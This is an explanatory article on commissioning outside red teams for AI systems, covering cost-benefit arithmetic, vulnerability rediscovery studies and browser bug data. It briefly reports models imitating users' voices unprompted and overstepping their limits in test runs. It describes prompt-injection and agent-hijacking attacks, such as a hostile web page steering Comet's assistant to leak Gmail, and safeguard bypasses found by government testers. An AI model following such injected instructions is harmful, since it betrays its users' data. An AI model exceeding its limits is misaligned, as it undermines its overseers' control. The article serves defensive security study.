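# External red teaming of high-value AI systems before attackers find the flaws

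## What red teaming is and who carries it out

In April 2025, the AI search company Perplexity had the security firm Trail of Bits attack Comet, a new web browser with a built-in AI assistant, before its public release. The testers showed that a hostile web page could make the assistant send a user's private Gmail messages to an attacker, and Perplexity's security lead credits them with helping to close the gaps before launch, according to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026).

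Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission, as an adversary would, to find flaws. The term has broadened since it was first applied to AI. A 2023 US executive order described it as a "structured testing effort" to uncover weaknesses in an AI system, which would cover almost any organised test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reproduces that definition. The narrower definition is more useful to a buyer because it keeps the focus on the adversary. Before they start, red teamers need a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want and what they can do. An exercise without a threat model may still be worth running, but it isn't red teaming in this narrower sense.

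### What each kind of test can find

Buyers can choose from four related services. The oldest is the penetration test, in which testers look for ways into an agreed list of machines or applications. They are good at finding unpatched servers and badly configured logins, but if the list leaves out the help desk, they won't learn that a caller can talk staff into resetting a password. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes how red teaming in computer security grew out of such isolated tests by adding physical entry, deception of staff and longer operations that also test how defenders react. A red team starts from what the attacker wants and takes any permitted route to it. Its coverage is patchy because a team that gets in one way may never try the others.

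A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way for every model. This makes models comparable, but limits the findings to what the benchmark's designers thought to test. Ahmad and colleagues value outside testers most where no reliable benchmark exists and nobody yet knows the system well enough to design one. When OpenAI had testers try the speech mode of its model GPT-4o, they found that the model would sometimes imitate the user's voice without being asked. A benchmark designed beforehand probably wouldn't have tested for this. Once a behaviour is known, anyone can write a test for it, and OpenAI does turn red-team findings into automated tests.

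Auditors examine the organisation as well as the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates verification, which confirms that a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it. The frontier AI audit it describes combines the two, with access to non-public records and staff. Red teaming is a form of evaluation under this distinction. Auditors can discover that managers hurried a safety sign-off to meet a launch date, which attacking the product would not reveal, but they cannot learn from records alone what a hostile web page can do to Comet.

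A bug bounty is a standing or timed offer to pay anyone who reports a valid vulnerability. It brings in many more people than a contract can, and the sums have grown. OpenAI now pays up to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). But *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared flaw-reporting system, points out that some AI bounties admit only invited researchers and that many exclude misuse and harmful content. A bounty also gives limited assurance because nobody has committed to testing the system. If no reports arrive, the system may be sound, or researchers may not have examined it.

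### What makes a system worth attacking

A high-value AI system has weights, data, permissions or capabilities that would be worth a serious attacker's effort. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's controls. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) lists weights among the property thieves may want, and Google's bug bounty covers ways of extracting them.

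Attackers would target a browser like Comet for the data and credentials it can reach. In an office, these include logged-in sessions on company systems, administrator access to cloud services, and the keys programs use to identify themselves to each other, according to United Nations University. An attacker who controls the assistant gets all of this without guessing a password. Attackers could also exploit what the assistant can do. Comet requests permission to send emails and modify calendar events, PPC Land reports, so a fraudster could use it to write to a colleague in the user's name.

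An attacker may also want dangerous knowledge, which a model can provide in its ordinary output. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws, to vetted customers only. OpenAI says the model helped develop working attacks on 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of these were previously unknown. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that these figures have had little independent verification so far. By contrast, an attacker would gain very little from exploiting any flaw in a chatbot that runs on a freely available model, answers questions about opening hours and cannot reach customer records.

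A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and exploitation is the use of that flaw by someone hostile. Trail of Bits found vulnerabilities in Comet and built working demonstrations. This was not exploitation, because the testers had Perplexity's permission. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, such as trained refusal, filters, monitoring or account bans. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to produce what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most requests in a prohibited area.

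Agent hijacking means making an AI agent, a system that acts as well as answers, follow an attacker's instructions hidden in material it reads. Security writers usually discuss it as a form of prompt injection. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a hijacking, and the hijacker may never log in to the system. A team whose threat model includes only malicious users could therefore spend weeks trying jailbreaks on Comet and miss the Gmail problem.

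### Why AI flaws differ from ordinary software bugs

With an ordinary bug, the same input usually produces the same failure, so an engineer can change a few lines and run the input again to check that the failure has gone. This works less well for AI. Language models typically generate text partly by chance, so an attack may fail nine times and work on the tenth. Longpre and colleagues write that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states.

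Testers therefore often report violation rates. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) gives results for 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, produced a violation 44% of the time. Every closed model from the leading developers stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. The figures call for some caution because they come from Scale AI, the vendor that employs the testers.

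Even an attack that works less than 1% of the time can be a serious risk if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt works with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and n at 100, that is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure and owners ban accounts, so the formula is only a rough guide. Monitoring and bans matter alongside refusals because they reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make.

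The other difference is that developers can often reduce a flaw without removing it. International Business Times reports that when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber without its deployment safety instructions, the model overstepped its limits in 0.07% of graded runs, or about seven in ten thousand, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. Sinha and colleagues give an older case, adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that an image classifier misreads them. Researchers have studied these for over a decade with little progress on a cure. Ordinary computing has a few such permanent problems too, including Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors that has no general fix. Engineers respond by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder to carry out and adding further layers of defence, and Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI.

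Tom's Hardware reports that a month after the Comet browser's debut, Brave, a rival browser maker, showed that a malicious comment on a public forum could lead to the takeover of a user's Perplexity account. In October 2025 Perplexity's own security team called malicious prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry". The April test may still have helped, since Perplexity says it closed the gaps Trail of Bits had found, and attackers could no longer count on those. Such a test leaves a buyer with fewer open routes for attack but doesn't guarantee that the whole class of flaw is gone.

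### Is it a branch of computer security?

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming and that the two professions should merge. Part of their evidence is a comparison, drawn from an earlier review, of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and no cyber paper did. The AI papers reported no planning with the owner beforehand, no scanning and no exploitation of ordinary software. Yet most AI products combine a model with layers of ordinary software, and an attacker will target whichever part is weakest.

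Opponents of the merger think the two kinds of system are fundamentally different. They want separate bounties and centres for handling reports, and they fear that adopting security's habits would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the distinction, and that parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe together.

The reply seems right for a product like Comet. Trail of Bits mapped how data moved between the user's machine and Perplexity's servers, which is standard security work, before attacking the assistant. The reply is weaker when the question is whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon, because there may be no network to break into and the scarce skill is biology. Sinha and colleagues allow for this by telling security teams to consult virologists, chemists or psychologists when the risk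 calls for them. A count of papers also measures what teams publish, which may be a poor guide to what they do.

Majumdar and colleagues also want AI testers to learn from security, but they think security practitioners had already narrowed red teaming to breaking finished systems, when its older purpose was to question a plan before anyone built it. A red team in that older sense might have asked whether Comet's assistant needed access to email at all. After the test, Trail of Bits similarly advised giving an agent only the permissions its job requires.

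### In-house, contracted and independent testers

Longpre and colleagues classify testing by how independent the testers are, with first-party testing done in-house. When Microsoft was building Bing Chat on OpenAI's GPT-4, more than 50 specialists from across the company attacked the product in weekly rounds, according to Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*. An internal team can start early and see everything. Ahmad and colleagues add that in-house testing may be the only practical choice where trade secrets or legal limits keep outsiders away.

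Second-party testers work under contract, as Trail of Bits did for Perplexity. They bring a new perspective, but the owner chooses and pays them, and usually has a large say in what they may attack and publish. Third-party testers are independent of the owner. Longpre and colleagues say that third-party testing widens participation, avoids conflicts of interest and responds quickly to new problems, and they complain that policy debates focus too much on in-house and contracted tests before release. Here, "outside team" means either contracted or independent testers.

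A third-party tester can still have a stake in the results. Brave's work on Comet was third-party, but Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, introduce it while describing the browsing agent that Brave was developing itself. Independent researchers may also work without the owner's permission, usually with only the access the public has, and "red teaming" describes such work only loosely. Some writers, including Brundage and colleagues, call an assessor a third party even when the company being assessed pays the fee. Readers of a test report learn more by asking who paid, who set the scope and who could stop publication than by relying on these labels.

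Testers can also move from one arrangement to another. Zhang's *Partnering with OpenAI* recounts how the security firm Hacktron reported flaws through OpenAI's bug bounty before OpenAI took it on as a partner, with priority given to connections to other companies' services.

### From war games to specialist firms

The "red" in red teaming comes from the Prussian army, whose officers used red pieces for the enemy in tabletop war games in the early 19th century. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. Majumdar and colleagues date red teaming's move into computing to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency used red teams to assess the security of classified systems. Hired "tiger teams" did similar work in the 1990s. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red-team units to challenge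 its own assumptions.

In 2022, OpenAI had outside testers examine its image generator, DALL-E 2. They found a way past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, which the company strengthened before deployment. In August 2022 it began recruiting testers for GPT-4, and eventually enlisted 41 researchers and professionals in fields from nuclear risk to education. A mass public exercise followed in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference. By the start of 2026, government institutes in Britain and the United States were testing models before release. Specialist firms were also testing AI systems by then; Trail of Bits, for example, had worked on Comet in April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside firm, would work alongside its own staff and use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences.

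## Deciding whether to look for flaws before attackers do

A red team costs money and produces a list of weaknesses that could leak. An owner considering one needs to know how much loss it is likely to prevent. The calculation is simple, but it depends on a probability that nobody can measure directly and that security researchers have debated for two decades.

### The calculation

Suppose that a test finds N serious flaws. For each flaw, p is the chance that an attacker would have found it and used it before somebody fixed it anyway, L is the loss the attack would cause, and f is the chance that the fix works. C is the cost of the test, and H is any harm that comes from revealing flaws to people who would not otherwise have learned of them. Then:

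net benefit = N × p × L × f − C − H

In an invented example, a team finds five serious flaws in an AI assistant that can read a company's customer records. An attack through any one of them would cost $50 million, each fix has an 80% chance of working, the test costs $500,000 and nothing leaks from the test. If attackers were certain to use all five flaws, fixing them would avoid an expected loss of 5 × $50 million × 0.8, or $200 million. If p, the chance that attackers use a given flaw, is 8%, the test avoids $16 million of expected loss. At 0.1% it avoids only $200,000, which is less than the test costs. The test breaks even when p is 0.25%, or one flaw in 400.

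The same findings can therefore be worth many times the fee or less than it, and the buyer can't tell which from the test report. A report that grades five flaws by severity gives the buyer N and some idea of L, but not p. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) criticize earlier research on bounties for a similar gap, because it mostly counted reports or graded their severity. They argue that a report's value also depends on whether an attacker would have found the flaw before the owner's own staff could find and fix it.

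For an outside team, this means counting only the flaws that the internal team would have missed or found too late. If the internal team would have caught four of the five in time, the outside team has contributed one. At 8%, finding that flaw avoids $3.2 million of expected loss, and the break-even point rises to 1.25%.

The formula also assumes that losses add up, and often they don't. If all five flaws lead to the same records, the company can suffer the loss only once, and attackers find the flaws independently, then the avoided loss at 8% is about $13 million rather than $16 million. N is also only a forecast before the test, and the team may find nothing.

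An owner can decide without an exact value for p by working out the break-even point, (C + H) ÷ (N × L × f), and asking whether p is plausibly higher. Sometimes the answer is obvious. If the worst attack on a chatbot that gives out opening hours would cost $20,000, finding five flaws with the same chance of a fix could not justify a $500,000 test, even if attackers were certain to use every one. For a more valuable system, the owner needs some evidence about what attackers find.

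### Rescorla's objection

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Rescorla argued that p may be so low, and H so high, that looking for flaws does little good. The argument is about software that many people have installed on their own machines.

If a friendly researcher finds a flaw in such software and tells the maker, the maker publishes a patch, and the announcement alerts every attacker to the flaw. Many users are slow to install patches, so attackers break into the machines that remain open. The cost of those intrusions is C_pub. If an attacker finds the flaw first, a small group exploits it secretly, at an additional cost of C_priv, until somebody notices and the maker publishes a patch. The cost C_pub then follows as before. A friendly researcher who finds the flaw first therefore saves C_priv.

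But there is another possibility, which is that nobody else ever finds the flaw. Had the researcher kept quiet, there would have been no intrusions at all. If r is the chance of rediscovery, the independent finding of a vulnerability that someone else has already found, then disclosure reduces the expected cost only when:

r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

The left side is the expected damage from silence, assuming that everyone who rediscovers the flaw is hostile. The right side is the damage from disclosure. If the secret phase and the public phase do equal damage, r has to exceed 50%. Rescorla thought the secret phase would usually do less damage, because fewer attackers know about the flaw and heavy use of it would soon alert a watchful administrator. If so, r has to be even higher.

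To estimate r, Rescorla asked whether software runs out of flaws. If researchers were depleting a limited supply, they should find fewer flaws as a program aged, and two people searching it would often find the same ones. Records from a public vulnerability database showed little sign of depletion. On the reading most favorable to depletion, half of a program's flaws were found in about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion at all. If the supply of flaws is practically unlimited, two searchers will almost never find the same one.

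Rescorla then assumed that somebody hostile would eventually find every flaw. Even then, immediate disclosure was not clearly justified, because people prefer a loss later to the same loss now. With future losses discounted at 3% a year, hostile discovery would have to be about 12% more costly than friendly discovery to justify disclosing at once, and Rescorla doubted that it was. The calculation already included several assumptions that favoured disclosure and left out the cost of the search. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not show a benefit that matched the effort of finding flaws, though it did not show that finding them was useless. Some of that effort might do more good if spent on user education and better ways of responding.

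This is a serious objection to any test whose findings end in a public patch. Even if the tester shows that a flaw is dangerous, silence might have been safer. Critics mostly attacked the low value of r. In a mailing-list thread also titled *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, another participant replied that, in his experience, the bugs he found were very much the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) agreed that the extent of rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

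### How often two people find the same flaw

OpenSSL is encryption software that supported as much as two-thirds of web traffic in 2014. It had contained a serious flaw, now known as Heartbleed, for three years when a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm independently found it within a few days of each other (Herr, Schneier and Morris, *Taking Stock*, 2017). The flaw could leak the private keys that protect a website's traffic. There is no known case of attackers using Heartbleed in an operation, although many people suspect that some did while it was still secret (Ablon and Bogart, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, RAND, 2017). If the supply of flaws were unlimited and searchers found them at random, two of them finding this one in the same week would be a remarkable coincidence.

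Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, examined Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 to see how often people independently found the same flaw. Microsoft had credited outside finders for 182 vulnerabilities. Ozment used the finders' own announcements and emails to check which of them had worked independently, and confirmed independent discoveries of 14 vulnerabilities, or 7.69%. In one case, Microsoft received reports of the same flaw on 6 May, 20 June and 7 July 2004, and published the patch on 13 July.

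Ozment's method probably undercounts rediscoveries. Once a patch is public, people who later find the same flaw have no reason to report it, so Ozment could see a rediscovery only if it happened while Microsoft was working on the patch, which usually took less than three months. The method also misses rediscoveries by attackers, who don't report them to Microsoft.

Ozment also suggests that searchers find the same flaws because they use similar tools and concentrate on the small part of a product where security matters most. When somebody publishes a new type of flaw, others look for it in the products they know. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 vulnerabilities in image-processing libraries.

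Herr and colleagues used a much larger dataset of 2,679 vulnerability records from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system, and OpenSSL. Nearly all were of high or critical severity. At least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of them, with rates ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original report. Atefi and colleagues studied a later and larger set of browser reports and found rediscovery rates of 8.63% for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 9.27% for Firefox in the versions that ordinary users run.

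Ablon and Bogart obtained records of more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, from a private group that developed them over 14 years. The flaws were zero-days, meaning no public patch existed. The researchers checked how many of these flaws other people had found and made public. The median share was 5.76% over a year and 0.87% over 90 days. Over the full 14 years, it was 40%.

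The following table applies these rates to the invented example. Most people who rediscover a flaw may be harmless, so the last column gives the share of rediscoveries that would have to end in an attack for the test to break even.

| Study and period | Rediscovery rate | Loss avoided if every rediscovery led to an attack | Share that must lead to an attack to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment, while Microsoft prepared a patch | 7.69% | $15.4 million | 3.3% |
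| Herr and colleagues, all four programs | 12.7% | $25.4 million | 2.0% |
| Ablon and Bogart, one year | 5.76% | $11.5 million | 4.3% |
| Ablon and Bogart, 90 days | 0.87% | $1.7 million | 29% |

### Why the rates disagree

Time explains only part of the disagreement. A flaw that stays open for years gives more people a chance to find it, but the estimates differ even over about the same interval. In Herr and colleagues' data, other people had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws three months after the first report, while RAND's figure for about that interval is below 1%.

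The kind of flaw probably matters more. RAND's exploit developers wanted flaws that would stay useful to a customer, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such people look for different flaws than public researchers do, and use different techniques. Automated testing, which feeds a program large amounts of junk input until it crashes, often finds different flaws than a person reading code does. The other studies include whatever people reported, so they include more flaws that are easy to find. The bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues figures showing a rediscovery rate of 16.9% for its most severe category of flaw and 28.1% for the next. If the worst flaws also tend to be the hardest to find, these figures also suggest that harder flaws are rediscovered less often.

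The studies also count different events. Herr and colleagues count any case in which two independent parties report the same flaw to its maker. RAND counts a collision only if the flaw became public, so it would miss a flaw that two groups both kept secret. Poor records also add noise. OpenSSL's list credits only one of Heartbleed's two discoverers. In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues mistakenly counted some duplicates from Google's automated testing system, and correcting the data lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

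None of these rates is p. The rates from Microsoft, Google and Mozilla come from people who report flaws, whereas the buyer of a test is worried about people who don't. RAND's data come from the offensive side, but its method gives the share of attackers' flaws that researchers also find. An owner with a fresh test report needs the share of researchers' flaws that attackers also hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers hold 200 flaws and friendly researchers report 2,000, with ten flaws on both lists. RAND's method would give 5%, but the owner needs the other figure, 0.5%. In the example where the test breaks even at 0.25%, 0.5% would still be enough, but it leaves much less room than the published rates suggest.

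### How far this answers the objection

The measurements refute the idea that rediscovery is too rare to matter. Ozment also challenged the idea that the supply of flaws is endless, finding signs that flaws were running out in OpenBSD, an operating system whose records show when each flaw entered the code. Ozment's subsequent work with more data still showed a decline, but a later and slower one.

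Even so, the published rates alone don't satisfy Rescorla's inequality. At Herr and colleagues' rate of 12.7%, secret exploitation would have to do almost seven times as much harm as public exploitation before disclosure was worthwhile, and at Ozment's 7.69%, twelve times as much. RAND's 40% requires only one and a half times as much, but that figure covers 14 years, and few owners would leave a known flaw open for so long. Someone could accept all these measurements and still think that Rescorla was right about installed software that is patched slowly.

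The better reply for red teaming is that C_pub can be close to zero. Rescorla acknowledged that automatic patching would make disclosure look more attractive, because it leaves fewer open machines to attack. Testing before launch can reduce exposure further. Trail of Bits reported the Gmail flaw in Comet before the browser reached the public, so the fix exposed no existing users. C_pub can also be close to zero for a model that runs only on its owner's servers, because the owner can change it for everybody at once without first publishing the details. If C_pub is near zero, almost any chance of rediscovery favours fixing the flaw, and the owner only has to decide whether the test is worth its fee. The objection still largely applies to models with downloadable weights, because their makers cannot update the copies that other people already hold.

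### What changes when the target is an AI system

All the rediscovery rates above come from ordinary software, so using any of them in a calculation about AI without adjustment would be rash. Some adjustments strengthen the case for testing and others weaken it.

A company can reset leaked passwords, but it cannot recall stolen model weights. Rescorla expected secret exploitation to be limited because heavy use would give the attacker away. However, a thief who wants the weights needs to succeed only once, and detecting the theft afterward doesn't undo it. C_priv could therefore easily be many times C_pub. If the loss in the invented example were $500 million per flaw instead of $50 million, the test would break even at a p of 0.025%, or one flaw in 4,000.

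It is also less clear what counts as the same flaw. An attacker can word a malicious instruction to an AI assistant in endless ways, so two people will seldom write the same one. If each wording counts as a separate flaw, rediscovery almost never happens and fixing one flaw achieves almost nothing. But many people may find the same route from a hostile web page through the assistant to the user's email. Brave found a related weakness only a month after Comet's debut, so attackers could perhaps have found it about as quickly. Owners should therefore count routes rather than wordings when they estimate N and p, and prefer fixes that close a whole route, such as removing the assistant's access to email.

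Attacks also sometimes transfer, meaning that a technique developed against one model works on another. Anyone attacking similar products might therefore find a flaw in a company's assistant, which raises p even for a product that few attackers have heard of. Transfer also raises H, because publishing a technique may expose other companies that have had no chance to respond.

The chance that a fix works, f, is often lower for AI systems than for ordinary software, because some AI flaws have no complete cure. If f is 20% instead of 80%, the test in the example avoids $4 million instead of $16 million when p is 8%. The test still pays, but an owner who assumes ordinary software's 80% will overestimate its benefit.

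Finally, attacks are taking less effort and time to develop. In the RAND data, which end in 2016, exploit developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had found into a working exploit, and 71% of exploits took a month or less. At that median, one person working alone would need about 57 years to produce the 948 Linux attacks that OpenAI credits to GPT-6 Cyber. The comparison is loose because the targets differ and the count is OpenAI's own. Criminals also can't simply sign up for that model, but they can download others. In Scale AI's 2026 test, the leading open-weight model produced violations far more often than the leading developers' closed models. A violation may be well short of a working attack, so the test is better evidence that help is available than of how useful that help is.

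If testers and attackers use similar models on the same code, they will probably find more of the same flaws. Ozment gave shared tools as one reason for overlap, and Herr and colleagues argue that a widely available tool is more likely to end up in malicious hands. Rates from 2002 to 2017 may therefore be too low for the years ahead. But the same models also help the owner's staff, and each flaw they find and fix in time leaves one fewer for an outside team to add to N. An owner with a capable internal team could therefore face a higher p than before and still have less reason to pay outsiders to search.

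## What outside testers find that internal teams miss

Any complicated system almost certainly has flaws that its internal team will miss or find too late. Outsiders might find them for several different reasons, and an owner could get some of the same benefits without hiring an outside team.

### Four reasons why outsiders might help

Outsiders may find flaws that internal teams miss because they don't share the builders' assumptions. People who designed an assistant to resist strangers may never consider a hostile colleague. If this explanation is right, outsiders with no more skill or time than the builders should still find flaws in places the builders had examined and thought safe. Their advantage should also shrink as they get to know the system and the people who made it. The cleanest test would give two equally skilled teams, one from inside the company and one from outside, the same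 number of hours to look for flaws.

Outsiders may instead have expertise that the company lacks. A software company may employ hundreds of engineers but nobody who has grown a virus in a laboratory. If expertise explains the extra findings, they should fall mostly within the specialists' field, and outsiders without that training should do no better than the staff. Hiring one virologist might then be more useful than contracting a team of generalists.

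External testers may also find flaws that internal teams miss simply because there are more of them. A thousand people will try more things than ten, whoever employs them. If so, new flaws should keep turning up as testers join, though more and more slowly, and it should matter little who the new testers are. An owner could get the same effect from more staff or from software that attacks automatically.

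Finally, outsiders may have no stake in a clean result. An employee who reports a serious flaw in the week before a launch makes trouble for colleagues, and possibly for whoever decides on promotions. The internal team may well have found the flaw too, so the teams would differ in how severely they grade their findings and which ones reach the person who approves the launch, rather than in how many they find. Someone could measure this by planting known flaws in a product and tracking what each team does about them. This is the only explanation that depends on the testers' independence, and a firm that hopes for a second contract may not be very independent.

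None of the researchers discussed below ran these tests, so their evidence is indirect.

### Two browsers and 31,000 reports

The best direct comparison of insiders and outsiders comes from ordinary software. Atefi and colleagues collected the security reports in the issue trackers of Chromium (2008 to 2022) and Firefox (2012 to 2022). Both projects pay outsiders for reports and have staff who look for flaws.

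| | Chromium | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 25,358 | 6,066 |
| Reports from outsiders | 12,221 | 1,837 |
| Reports from insiders | 13,137 | 4,229 |
| Reports that duplicate an earlier one | 3,905 | 1,262 |
| Share of outsiders' reports that affect stable releases | 78.9% | 57.8% |
| Share of insiders' reports that affect stable releases | 50.1% | 45.9% |

Stable releases are the versions that ordinary people use. Development releases come earlier, and mostly testers and bug hunters run them.

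The comparison depends on knowing who reported what. For Chromium, the researchers sorted reporters by email address and, where the address left doubt, read the person's other reports and comments. They identified the actual outside reporter's address for 98% of the valid external reports. Firefox took more work. They began with the labels that Mozilla attaches to outside reports and bounty claims, then searched the comments and found about 650 reports that seemed to come from Mozilla's staff but came from outsiders. They also checked by hand about 50 people who appeared to belong to both groups, and matched names against Mozilla's published advisories. These steps kept them from crediting Mozilla's staff with a large part of the outsiders' work, and let them tell the two groups apart in 97% of cases.

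The two groups reported different kinds of flaws. Chromium's insiders most often reported out-of-bounds errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory reserved for it (32.5% of their reports). Outsiders most often reported expired pointers, where a program keeps using memory it has already released. In Firefox, both groups most often reported out-of-bounds errors, but outsiders found the most flaws in the code that represents the structure of web pages, while insiders found the most in a compiler that speeds up JavaScript. Outsiders also reported more flaws graded critical than insiders did. For both browsers, the groups differed significantly in all five attributes that Atefi and colleagues tested: release, severity, type of weakness, component and programming language.

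With this many reports, even a small difference would be statistically significant. Some of the differences are large, but they may partly reflect where each group was looking, since staff spend more time on unreleased code. When the researchers looked only at stable releases, out-of-bounds errors became the most common type for both insiders and outsiders in both browsers. The groups still differed significantly in severity, weakness type, component and language. Bounties may explain some of the difference in severity, because both programmes pay more for severe flaws.

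The duplicates allow a rough lower bound on how many flaws the insiders missed. Even if every one of Chromium's 3,905 duplicates matched an outsider's report with an insider's, at least 8,316 of the 12,221 outside reports, or 68%, would concern flaws that no insider had reported. The same calculation for Firefox gives only 31%, because duplicates are more common there relative to outside reports. These figures don't show that the insiders would never have found the flaws, because the records leave out later discoveries, as Ozment's did.

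The records also can't separate the possible reasons for the difference. At least 1,297 outsiders reported flaws in Chromium's stable releases, so their numbers must have helped, but they also brought different skills and habits. Atefi and colleagues cite theoretical work by Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) suggesting that having different teams test software in parallel is efficient, because they are likely to use different test cases and expertise. They also cite *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), for which Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 software testers and hackers and found important differences in how the groups find flaws, develop their skills and run into difficulties. Interviews can suggest why two groups find different flaws, which a bug tracker rarely records, but they can't show how many more flaws are found as a result.

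Rediscovery rates also differ between stable and development releases. The rates given earlier, 8.63% for Chromium and 9.27% for Firefox, cover only stable releases. In development releases, the rate was lower for Chromium, at 4.26%, and higher for Firefox, at 12.37%. These raw rates are hard to interpret because many more outsiders examined the stable releases, and because Chromium's developers took an average of 81 days to fix a flaw in a stable release but only 12 days in a development release. Among flaws that had not yet been fixed, the chance of rediscovery in each following week was lower in stable releases, which suggests that testing during development removes many of the easy flaws.

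Rediscoveries also clustered in the first few days after a report, with a long tail after that. Atefi and colleagues infer that a limited pool of flaws is quick to find, and that others can stay hidden for a long time. An owner who brings in an outside team before the staff have worked through the easy flaws will pay outside rates for flaws the staff would soon have found.

### Outsiders as stand-ins for attackers

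The browser data only partly support a common reason buyers want an outside team, which is that they expect it to do what an attacker would do. Atefi and colleagues used comments in the trackers and a US government catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities to identify 37 Chromium and 18 Firefox flaws that somebody had exploited. Attackers may have used others without anyone noticing.

All the exploited Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 78.9% of outsiders' reports. In Firefox, 88.9% of exploited flaws did, compared with about 58% of outsiders' reports. The exploited flaws were also more severe. In Chromium, 71.4% were rated high severity, compared with 45.3% of outsiders' reports. In Firefox, 62.5% were rated critical, compared with 25.8%. These differences are statistically significant. XPConnect, the Firefox component that attackers exploited most often, was relatively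 rare in outsiders' reports. However, the most commonly exploited type of weakness in both browsers was also among the types outsiders reported most.

The researchers also compared exploited flaws with all other flaws, including those insiders reported. The difference in which releases were affected was again significant for both browsers. The difference in severity was significant for Firefox but fell just short of significance for Chromium. They didn't test exploited flaws against insiders' reports separately, but the flaws outsiders reported were closer to the exploited ones than insiders' were in the share that affected stable releases.

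Some of this may reflect what attackers choose to use, since a criminal has little reason to exploit a minor flaw in a test version that hardly anyone runs. Outsiders might find the same flaws as attackers if they had a reason to look for them. Atefi and colleagues recommend that bounty programmes reward the kinds of flaws that attackers exploit, although they caution that 37 and 18 cases may be too few to generalise from. A buyer who commissions a team can steer it towards such flaws more directly, by giving it a threat model and asking it to target a particular asset in the product that customers will use. A team that tries to produce as many findings as possible will probably look for other flaws.

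### What government testers found in AI systems

The evidence about AI systems is thinner. Much of it comes from developers' accounts of a few red-team engagements against their own systems.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access and later attacked the released product. It found two new traditional software vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in a user's session, and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in.

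CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit these flaws, because OpenAI's product had other protections. On further analysis, CAISI's testers combined the flaws with agent hijacking, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

CAISI's team seems to have succeeded mainly through rare expertise, since it included people who knew computer security and people who knew how to attack AI agents. A conventional penetration tester might have reported two apparently harmless bugs, and someone who only wrote jailbreaks might never have found them. The case is weaker evidence for the value of an outside perspective, because the team also trusted the product's protections at first. They made progress because they questioned that initial conclusion.

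The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether users could get past the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to obtain help with biological weapons. It began in May 2025, continued through both releases that summer, and met with OpenAI roughly once a week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response to these reports, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained its filters. One set of flaws allowed harmful material to enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI says that testing the whole product was especially useful here. A team responsible for one filter might not notice that some material never reached it.

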